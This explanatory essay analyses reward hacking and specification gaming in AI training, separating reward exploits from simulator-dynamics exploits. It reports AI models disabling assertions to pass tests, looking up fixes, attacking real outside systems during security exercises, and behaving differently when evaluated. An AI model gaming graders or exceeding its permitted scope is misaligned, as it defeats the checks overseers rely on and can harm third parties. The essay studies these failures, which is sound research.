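The tests can also be at fault when the environment is sound. In 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its own evaluation logs for cheating. One of its examples comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from open-source software. OpenAI's o4-mini had to fix a program that stopped at a failed assertion, a line of code that halts the program if a condition is false. The bug report suggested removing the duplicate entries that caused the failure. The model disabled the assertion instead, and its solution passed the tests.

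Disabling the assertion is a reward exploit. A programmer in a real project can do the same, so the environment needs no correction, and the edit would pass even in a perfectly cleaned repository. A test that checked for the duplicates would have rejected it.

CAISI calls cases like this "grader gaming", and uses "solution contamination" for an agent that gets information it would not have in the realistic setting. This distinction is close to the one between reward exploits and dynamics exploits. In a single run of 498 tasks per model, CAISI found five tasks that o4-mini passed with a solution fitted to the tests, and two that o3 passed after reading a newer version of the code. It found no successful cases of either kind for the other three models, though it warns that its search tool may have missed some. CAISI had switched on internet access so that agents could install the software they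 needed, which also let o3 look up the fix.

Grader gaming also happens outside programming tests. In a security exercise, GPT-4o was supposed to make a test server hang by using a particular flaw. It overloaded the server with data instead, and the grader recorded a success because it checked only whether the server was responding. A real server would probably have hung too, so this resembles the flipped Lego brick, where the measurement was accurate but of the wrong thing.

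### Where an exploit happens and what causes it

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* sorts exploits by the part of the system they target. An evaluator-level exploit targets whatever assigns the score, such as a program that checks answers or a second language model acting as judge. For instance, an agent might use formatting that the judge tends to score highly, regardless of the answer's quality. An environment-level exploit tampers with the surrounding tools, logs or tests, for example by rewriting a test so it always passes.

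Of the survey's two other levels, one covers superficial features of an answer, such as length, and the other covers shortcuts that skip the intended work. The survey doesn't place every case in the table below, so the levels for copying a fix and disabling an assertion are inferred from its definitions.

| Behaviour | Level in the survey | Label from the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a fix from later commits | Shortcut that skips the work | Dynamics exploit, or mixed if the agent has to find the fix itself |
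| Disabling an assertion | Evaluator | Reward exploit |
| Winning over a model that acts as judge | Evaluator | Reward exploit |
| Rewriting the tests that set the score | Environment | Reward exploit, if programmers may normally edit tests |

The biggest departure is in the last row. Programmers edit tests all the time, so an environment that lets an agent do it is usually realistic. The mistake is to calculate the score from a file that the agent can change. CAISI restores the original tests before grading, so the agents that edited them gained nothing. If the tests are locked in the intended setting, letting the agent edit them is a second fault, and the exploit is mixed.

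The first row differs from the survey in the opposite way. An agent that copies a fix leaves the tests and logs alone, so it doesn't fit the survey's environment level, even though the environment made the copying possible. An engineer could reasonably use the survey's levels to decide what to monitor, because they show where to look for tampering, but they are less useful for deciding what to repair.

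### Cheating without a faulty training reward

Gui's agents earned nothing by searching for the later commits, because those commits were gone. Their attempts weren't exploits under the definitions used for simulators, which require an exploit to score well. No fault in the test environment can explain why the agents tried.

Gui's explanation is that the agents learned to search during training, in environments that did leak the answer. This is plausible, but Gui didn't train any models to test it. The forum post *confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguishes *task gaming*, which is cheating on a task stated in the prompt for whatever reason, from *misspecified-reward exploitation*, which is using a strategy that earned high reward in training although the developers would have preferred not to reward it. We can identify task gaming from a single conversation, but identifying misspecified-reward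 exploitation requires knowing what reward the model trained on, so we can't take Gui's explanation for granted.

Each can occur without the other. A model trained on people's ratings may learn to flatter them. Flattery is an unwanted way to earn reward, but it doesn't cheat on any stated task. Conversely, the post notes that training on documents about reward hacking can make a model game tasks, and that gaming can arise even when every outcome in training was labelled correctly. It also mentions speculation that a sound reward may teach a model to persist, and that this persistence leads it to cheat when it gets stuck. That would fit Gui's agents fairly well, since they usually started searching after an honest attempt stalled.

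A comment under the post quotes METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR notes that models receive no reward for their scores on its tests, and treats cheating there as evidence that they learned to cheat in training. The post's author replies that this is one plausible cause among several. One way to test this would be to train two copies of a model on the same tasks and tests, leave the later commits in only one copy's repositories, and then see which copy searches for later commits when there are none.

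The post's terms don't separate wrong rewards from wrong environments, though. If a model learned to copy fixes from badly cleaned repositories, its developers would have preferred not to reward that, so it would count as misspecified-reward exploitation under the post's definition even if the tests were fine. We therefore need to ask separately why the behaviour was rewarded and whether the model does it because it was rewarded before.

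### A real network described as a simulation

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were taking part in security exercises with fictional targets. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet.

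This reverses the usual problem with a simulator, where agents get results that the real world would not have given them, as Sims's twitching swimmers did. The Claude models were supposed to act where nothing they did could affect outsiders, but their actions had real effects on outsiders.

In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning regularly referred to the internet as simulated. In September it still called the misconfiguration the "proximate cause" and believed proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. But it now also judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue, and kept pursuing the task even when this could do harm.

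Anthropic replayed the incidents, changing only how clear it was to Claude Mythos 5 that its surroundings were real. When this was clearer, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence that they were real was unambiguous. A mistaken belief about the environment therefore can't be the whole explanation.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. In replays from that incident, it engaged with the company's system about 69 percent of the time. With further evidence that the company was real, it still did so 67 percent of the time. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the figure to 23 percent, and an explicit prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero. So this model's behaviour depended on whether it seemed to have permission.

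The harm needed both the open connection and a model that would use it, much as a mixed exploit needs two faults. However, the second fault was in the model's behaviour, not in the exercise's scoring. The models were looking for secret data belonging to a fictional target. Outsiders' systems presumably didn't contain that data, so attacking them would have earned nothing.

This kind of behaviour can also occur without a misconfiguration. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately enabled internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions that went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations.

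Anthropic looked for a cause in training and found no single one. Milder forms of the biased reasoning appeared in 3.4 percent of Mythos 5's training episodes early on and 2.0 percent later. If the reward had been directly teaching the habit, we would expect the habit to become more common. Anthropic suggests that models may tend to assume they are in a simulation because so many of their training environments are simulations.

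Flawed training can still produce such behaviour. Anthropic deliberately trained one version of Claude Opus 4.8 in environments that encouraged reward hacking. In a simplified simulation of another company's security incident, that version carried out the attack in 38 percent of runs, while none of eight ordinary Claude models did so in any run.

Training can also reduce biased reasoning. Anthropic had built some environments in which the task was impossible and the model earned reward only by accepting failure, but it left them out when it trained the released version of Mythos 5. It now considers this a mistake. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, the released model averaged about 4.1 for biased reasoning, compared with about 2.8 for a version trained with a wider set of these environments.

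## Would better objectives alone have prevented the behaviour?

Anthropic's impossible tasks changed two things at once, since they gave the model new environments and also rewarded it for accepting failure. That result can't tell us whether a better reward alone would have worked. The simulator cases tell us more, but people who blame an exploit on a bad objective may be making any of three claims:

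- A correct reward function would have been enough.
- A correct specification of the whole task, including the environment, would have been enough.
- An agent that wanted the real-world outcome its designers wanted would not have used a simulator bug.

### Is a correct reward enough?

Few people explicitly defend the claim that better rewards alone would prevent specification gaming, but accounts of gaming can imply it. In *Specification gaming examples in AI*, the 2018 post that introduced the list of examples, Krakovna attributes gaming to a poorly specified objective. If that were the only cause, a well-chosen reward would be enough to prevent it.

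Better objectives alone would not have prevented dynamics exploits. NERO's developers wanted their robots to get past the walls and rewarded them for doing so, but the robots still learned to climb the walls. In the crate example, clipping was still the best policy when only the reward was corrected.

Some other reward would have worked, even with faulty dynamics. For example, the designers could give the agent 1 point whenever it does what their preferred policy would do in the same state. That policy would then earn the maximum at every step under any dynamics. But designers who could write this reward would already have the policy and would not need to train one.

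Amodei and colleagues mention a more general result. An agent often sees only part of its situation, but there is always a reward, computed from its actions and observations, that is equivalent to the true objective. They add that this reward is often too complicated to use. It also depends on the dynamics. To compute it, we keep track of a belief $b$, which gives the probability of each state the agent might be in. After action $a$ and observation $o$, the belief becomes

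$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o\mid s')\sum_s T(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s)}{P(o\mid b,a)}$$

where $O(o\mid s')$ is the probability of that observation in state $s'$. The equivalent reward is the true reward averaged over $b$. If we use the simulator's dynamics for $T$, the belief follows the crate through the wall and clipping is still worth 9 points. If we use the target dynamics, seeing a crate halfway through a wall has probability zero, and the formula divides by zero. The result therefore guarantees an equivalent reward for a known world, but not one that makes up for a faulty simulator.

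Under Ngo and colleagues' broader definition of misspecified reward, a correct reward for Sims's swimmers would have to subtract any speed that came from numerical error. Calculating that amount requires simulating the same movement more accurately, so the improvement would come from better physics, as it did with DARC's correction.

People can also build beliefs about the world into a reward without meaning to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses a three-state problem to show how much damage this can do. The agent starts in a waiting state, which it leaves with a small probability at each step. It then passes through a stepping stone, where it loses 1 point per step, and reaches a goal worth many points before returning to the waiting state.

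Suppose the goal is worth 20 points and the agent leaves the waiting state once in 100 steps. A full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 19 points, or about 0.19 per step. Suppose the coded reward then gives 1 point per step on the stepping stone, because it leads to the goal. Staying there forever now earns 1 point per step, while completing rounds earns about 0.21, so the agent stays and receives a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible average.

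People can produce such rewards when they compare short recordings, because they tend to prefer a move that leads somewhere promising even if it achieves nothing yet. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people judge single moves this way, the standard method of learning from comparisons, given enough data, recovers each state's long-run value instead of its reward. Long-run value depends on the dynamics. The learned reward fails even though the people in this model understand their world correctly. If they had false beliefs, those would end up in the reward too.

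### What does a correct specification still predict?

Krakovna and colleagues explicitly make the claim about whole tasks: "If the specification is right, the agent's creativity produces a desirable novel solution." Their example is Move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Players learn to make this kind of move only on the third or fourth line, but AlphaGo made it on the fifth. Dharna and colleagues quote David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo, recalling that some players thought the operator had made a mistake. AlphaGo won the game.

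Go suits the claim unusually well because a program can apply the rules exactly and winning is what the designers want. The simulated dynamics match the target dynamics and the coded reward matches the intended one, so no policy can score higher in the simulator than it would in a real game under the intended reward.

The claim is also hard to refute, because "specification" here covers the environment as well as the reward. Any exploit, including a dynamics exploit, then counts as proof that the specification was wrong.

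Krakovna and colleagues attribute these behaviours to misspecification "rather than any flaw in the RL algorithm". If so, better search should reveal faults that earlier algorithms missed in the same task. This seems to have happened in NetHack. Earlier algorithms trained on the Oracle task without discovering the hallucination trick, and Klissarov and colleagues suspect that theirs found it by exploring more deeply. But the choice of algorithm or starting model can also keep an agent away from a fault, as it did with Minecraft's phantom items.

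The claim also predicts that once the specification is right, finding higher-scoring policies can only help, but "right" here has to mean exactly right. The designers who estimated a floor's friction correctly on average still overrated whichever gait won, and almost any imperfection can reverse the ranking of some pair of policies. The claim is therefore little help with nearly right specifications, which are usually the best that designers of physical robots can hope for. Even an exact specification isn't always enough, because an agent can learn an undesired goal under a correct one, as Shah and colleagues point out.

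### Would an agent that cared about the real world ignore the bug?

Krakovna and colleagues ask whether designers could build agents that correct false assumptions instead of gaming them. *Environmental goals*, a page on the AI alignment website Arbital, describes what such an agent would have to want. A natural conclusion is that this agent would ignore a simulator bug, though neither source states this.

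In Arbital's example, designers want an agent to put an apricot on a plate. A person watches and presses a reward button when they see one there. This works until the agent can make a fake apricot easily or take control of the button. In a toy version that Arbital also proposes, the designers first restrict the agent's actions so that only a real apricot brings reward, then widen the range of actions until an easier method also works. According to Arbital, an agent trained with current methods would probably switch to the easier method, though the page notes that nobody had tested this.

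Dharna and colleagues recount a similar case, in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp objects and people judged its success from a single camera view. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be holding it. The researchers solved this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

Observing the outcome more closely can't solve the problem when the cause is a simulator bug, because no real crate moves during training. The simulator doesn't compute the outcome the designers want, which is a real delivery. To avoid clipping through walls for the right reason, the robot would have to know that it was in a simulator and that real walls are solid, and it would have to care more about real deliveries than simulated ones.

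Training on simulated return alone doesn't select for this. A common training method adjusts the policy's settings $\theta$ in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J_{\hat T,\hat R}(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim \hat T,\pi_\theta}\Big[\hat R(\tau)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

where $\tau$ is a run in the simulator and $\hat R(\tau)$ is its total coded reward, with later rewards discounted. In effect, the method makes actions more likely if they belong to high-scoring runs. The target dynamics and the intended reward don't appear anywhere in the formula.

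Suppose one robot aims to make real deliveries and refuses to clip through walls, while another aims only to maximise its simulated score. If the simulator has no bug worth exploiting, both carry the crate and score 6. If it has the wall bug, the first robot still scores 6 and the second scores 9. Training therefore favours the second robot exactly when the two aims lead to different behaviour. It could favour the first only if aiming for real deliveries happened to come with some skill that also raises its simulated score.

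An agent that tried to work out what its designers wanted would also have trouble. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) analyses an idealised agent that learns about its goal from observations. If we send it a large reward to indicate that we like something about the world, it may conclude that we liked the sending of the reward itself, and no observation can refute this.

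A dynamics exploit produces misleading evidence about what the designers want. If the reward depended on what would happen to a real crate, clipping should earn nothing. Clipping earns the robot 9 points, so the evidence available to it strongly suggests that its designers don't care about real crates.

An agent that knew about the simulator but didn't care about the world outside it could make matters worse. Ngo and colleagues describe how an agent might recognise whether it was training in a simulation or the real world, and use this to predict which misbehaviour people would penalise. They give an early example from digital evolution, in which simulated organisms evolved to detect when researchers were evaluating them, stopping an unwanted behaviour during the evaluation and resuming it afterwards.

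Even an agent with the right knowledge and the right concern might use the bug. Suppose the designers plan to deploy whichever robot scores highest in the simulator. A robot that wants real crates delivered, and would carry them around real walls, still has a reason to clip through simulated ones during training, since otherwise the designers will choose a different robot. Sims's small neural networks were far from capable of this kind of reasoning.

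### Treating the reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes making the agent less certain that its coded reward is correct. The agent treats that reward as evidence about the intended one, on the assumption that designers tend to choose rewards that produce good behaviour in the training world they have in mind.

Let $\phi$ count the features of a route, such as the number of grass squares it crosses. Let $w$ be the points the designers would truly assign to each feature, and $\hat w$ the points they wrote down. For a training world $\tilde M$, the assumption is

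$$P(\hat w\mid w,\tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[w\cdot\phi \mid \hat w,\tilde M\right]\right)$$

The expectation is the average true score of the routes an agent would take in $\tilde M$ if it followed the coded reward. $\beta$ measures how good the designers are at choosing rewards. The agent can use Bayes' rule to work out which values of $w$ are likely given $\hat w$.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a grid called Lavaland. The training maps had dirt and grass but no lava, while 5 percent of each test map was lava. The value of lava therefore doesn't affect the score of any training route, so the coded reward gives no information about it. The agent draws several possible sets of reward weights $w$ and plans for the worst case. If the values drawn for lava are −5, 0 and 5, it counts each lava square as −5 and goes around.

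Robots that planned this way entered lava less often than robots that took the coded reward literally. Both kinds did worse when the reward relied on a program that first classified every square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robots did worse because the program had a fair chance of mistaking some lava for a target. The cautious robots had a harder inference to make, because they reasoned from routes planned on terrain the program had classified. They had to find a reward that fitted those routes and also work out how uncertain that reward was.

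For a simulator exploit, the result depends on which training world we give the method. One version computes how an agent following the coded reward would behave in that world, then treats this behaviour as an expert's demonstration. If we give it the faulty simulator, the demonstration includes jamming the crate inside the wall. The method cannot identify this as a mistake because it assumes that the coded reward worked well in training.

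But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the training world as the one where the designers believe the agent will operate. The designers of the crate robot believed that walls were solid. In that world, no training route puts a crate inside a wall, so the robot should treat such states like lava and avoid them even in the faulty simulator. This would be an improvement, and it might require only a list of things the designers thought impossible instead of a complete set of correct physics. The robot would also need a feature that detects those things. An overlap between a crate and a wall is easy to check, but the error that sped up Sims's swimmers built up over many steps and would be harder to describe.

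Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a cautious agent avoids unfamiliar things even when they are good, such as a giant pot of gold. They suggest using the agent's uncertainty to ask the designers questions.

### When no reward both works and looks right

Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, prove that a person's false beliefs can mean that no reward both works and looks right to that person. In their example, an agent can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe state, and the agent can't act after reaching either. The person wants the agent to reach the safe state but thinks each switch does what the other does.

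Suppose the person thinks the left switch is safe, but the safe switch is the one on the right. The agent acts only once, so the reward can depend only on which switch it presses.

| Reward | What the person expects | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| More for the left switch | Safe | Unsafe |
| More for the right switch | Unsafe | Safe |
| The same for both | Either | Either |

The person would approve only the reward in the first row, which fails, and would call the reward in the second row a mistake even though it works.

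The result depends on rewarding the press. If the designers could reward arriving in the safe state, the same reward would work with either wiring, and the person would approve of it. The theorem shows that false beliefs can leave a problem with no acceptable reward, but not that they always do. Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that it rules out inverse reward design, which looks for one reward that fits both the imagined and the actual world. They also acknowledge that recovering the person's reward is enough when it leads the agent to the same states in both worlds.

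The false belief can still cause harm when the agent is rewarded for arrival. If the designer builds a simulator with the switches the wrong way round, an agent trained there will learn to press the left one and end up in the unsafe state after deployment. The reward is now correct, but the dynamics are wrong. The same mistake can therefore appear as a reward fault or a dynamics fault, depending on where the designer writes it down.

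Mechergui and Sreedharan propose transferring the person's expectations, rather than the reward, from the world the person imagines to the actual one. Their method first finds the states that no optimal policy would visit in the imagined world, since the person may want the agent to avoid them, and the states that every optimal policy would visit, since these may be goals. It then searches for a policy in the actual world that avoids the first set and visits the second. If there isn't one, it queries the person about particular states, such as whether the agent has to avoid them.

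The tests covered five kinds of grid problem, with grids of up to 12 by 12 squares. The method needed an average of about 1 to 14 questions, depending on the problem, and never violated an expectation. A version of inverse reward design violated an average of about 1 to 6. This comparison is rather uneven, because that version couldn't ask questions and left out the calculation of likely rewards used in the original inverse reward design. Also, a program with the correct answers, rather than a person, answered the method's questions.

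The method might generate a query about whether the crate robot has to avoid pushing crates into walls. That seems better than refusing everything unfamiliar, and it would give the designers a chance to discover the bug. But the method needs descriptions of both the actual world and the one the person imagines, and designers who had both could find the bug by comparing them.

### Do simulator bugs matter outside simulators?

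Krakovna and colleagues anticipate the objection that these cases are irrelevant to agents operating in the real world, which has no simulator bugs. If the objection is right, designers of deployed agents need to worry only about the reward.

The objection is partly right. When an agent both trains and acts in the real world, the simulated and target dynamics are the same, so the dynamics and interaction parts of the overestimate are zero and only the reward part remains. A dynamics exploit learned in a simulator also stops earning reward after deployment. A robot that learned to clip a crate through a wall will fail when it pushes a real crate against a real wall. A robot that learned to press the sensor will still earn 8 points. The first robot may still be dangerous if it is heavy or falls over, but its failure is easier to notice.

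Krakovna and colleagues reply that the real problem is a "failure of abstraction" rather than the bug. The designers worked with a simplified picture of the world, and the agent exploited what that picture left out. In their hypothetical example, the designers of a traffic management system assume, perhaps without thinking about it, that the routing software has no security vulnerabilities, and a clever enough agent finds one.

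Suppose the system breaks into the routing software and traffic really moves faster. The vulnerability is part of the real world, so the dynamics aren't wrong. The designers object to the break-in, but their reward didn't penalise it. Under our definitions for simulators, this is a reward exploit, unless the designers count secure software as part of the target world.

The objector is therefore right that, in the formal problem, the error ends up in the reward. But Krakovna and colleagues seem right about the cause. The designers left out a penalty because they believed the software was secure, and thinking harder about what they wanted from traffic wouldn't have corrected that belief.

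Bird and Layzell's evolved radio is better evidence for the reply than an imagined traffic system, because it happened in the real world. They expected the circuit to generate its own signal, but it picked up a radio signal in the laboratory instead. They concluded that evolution in hardware can exploit "any physical characteristic that can influence circuit behavior". The exploit still worked only because the score accepted a radio signal, so the case doesn't show that false beliefs about the world are enough on their own to cause the behaviour.

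It is less clear how often deployed agents will find such errors. The search that produced the sinking soft robots could try about a million bodies, and a bad one did no harm. A traffic system on real roads can't make that many attempts unnoticed. Language-model agents may need far fewer attempts, because they have already learned a lot about how software fails. *Incident-Arena* (2026), which tests whether agents can repair computer systems, reports that in an earlier version of its tasks an agent reached the grader through a flaw in the environment.

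### What each kind of case is evidence for

Reward exploits show that goals are hard to write down in a form that training can use. Some goals are easy to state but hard to train on. To win NetHack, a player has to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and return to the surface. A program can easily detect a win, but Dharna and colleagues explain that wins are too rare to teach an agent anything, so researchers usually train on the game score instead. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels killing monsters. Other goals, such as keeping a conversation suitably polite, are hard even to state.

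Dynamics exploits show that optimizers can find errors in designers' beliefs about the world, including unstated ones, but they are poor evidence that goals are hard to specify. Speed was a good measure for Sims's swimmers once the physics worked. Citing the whole of Krakovna's list as evidence that goals are hard to specify therefore overstates the case, since roughly a fifth to a third of the entries involve an error in the simulator.

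More accurate simulators should make dynamics exploits rarer, but they won't stop a robot from pressing the sensor. A mixed exploit, such as the phantom items in Minecraft, is weaker evidence for blaming either the simulator or the reward, because fixing either one would have prevented it.
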